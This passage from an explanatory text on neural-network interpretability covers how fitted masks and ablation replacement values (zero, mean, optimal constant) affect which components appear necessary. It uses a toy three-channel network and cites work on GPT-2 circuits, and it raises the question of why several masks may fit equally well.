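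De Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the mask to the model's own output instead of the correct label. They require all the class probabilities to stay similar, so a mask that kept the prediction "dog" but greatly raised its probability would also violate the limit.

### What replaces a removed feature

Closing a mask entry means replacing the feature with another value. Suppose channel 3's gated activation is 2.0 for this photo and averages 1.8 over all photos. If we replace it with zero, the "dog" score falls to 1.45 and the answer changes. If we replace it with the average, the score is 3.25 and the answer stays the same. Channel 3 is therefore necessary by the first test but not by the second. The first test measures everything the channel adds to the score, while the second measures only the effect of its difference from the average in this photo.

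Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a value can harm a network's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect we want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they use the constant that harms performance least. No constant carries information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from spoofing.

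They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, replacing its activation with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average, and 18% as much as using its activation on another random sentence. Much of the damage that researchers measure in such experiments may therefore come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component.

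The best constant can also mislead when the task is narrow. If every test sentence needs a name as its answer, the constant can supply the information "the answer is a name", making the component that normally computes it look dispensable. An average over the same sentences has this problem too. Gao and colleagues largely avoid it by averaging over all training text.

Even if the replacement for each unit is sensible, the combination can be unlike anything the network normally produces. Schulz and colleagues match the noise to each unit separately, so it lacks the similarity that real activations at neighbouring positions tend to have. Gao and colleagues argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so their circuits are unlikely to look better than they are. This is reasonable for an arbitrary replacement, but fitting searches many masks for those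 that help, and Schulz and colleagues' jump from 76.0% to 98.4% shows that it can find them.

A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant part with any value it took during training, instead of a fixed average. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass and do not consider their circuits fully faithful by that standard.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions. They recommend reporting each heatmap together with what the method substitutes for absent features. A fitted mask is incomplete without this information, because the same network and photo can give different masks when the substitute changes.

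### Several masks may fit

The masks (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) both preserve the answer "dog" in the three-channel network, the second with a score of 2.45. Both keep two channels, so a penalty on the number of open entries is the same for each, and which mask results from the fitting may depend on the starting values or random noise. Schulz and colleagues report that their heatmaps vary slightly between runs for this reason.

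Fitting may also fail to find the smallest mask. De Cao and colleagues fitted hard concrete masks to single sentences short enough for an exact search, and matched an optimal solution for only 33% of them. An older technique for training with random choices did so for 9%. Gao and colleagues had to remove some unnecessary parts from their circuits by hand.

Requiring the rest of the network to fail, as in the objective for speech models, helps when two parts do the same job. Suppose two channels each contribute 3 to the score and either is enough for "dog". A mask that keeps only one of them does not meet the requirement, because the other still produces the answer, so the circuit has to include both. But the requirement does not always single out one mask. In our example, the score is 0.45 without channels 2 and 3 and 1.00 without channels 1 and 3, so the masks that keep these pairs both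 meet it.

A researcher can fit the mask many times from different starting values and report how often each feature appears. In the example, channel 3 is in both masks. When the replacement value is zero, any mask that preserves the answer must include channel 3, because the other two channels together reach only 1.45.
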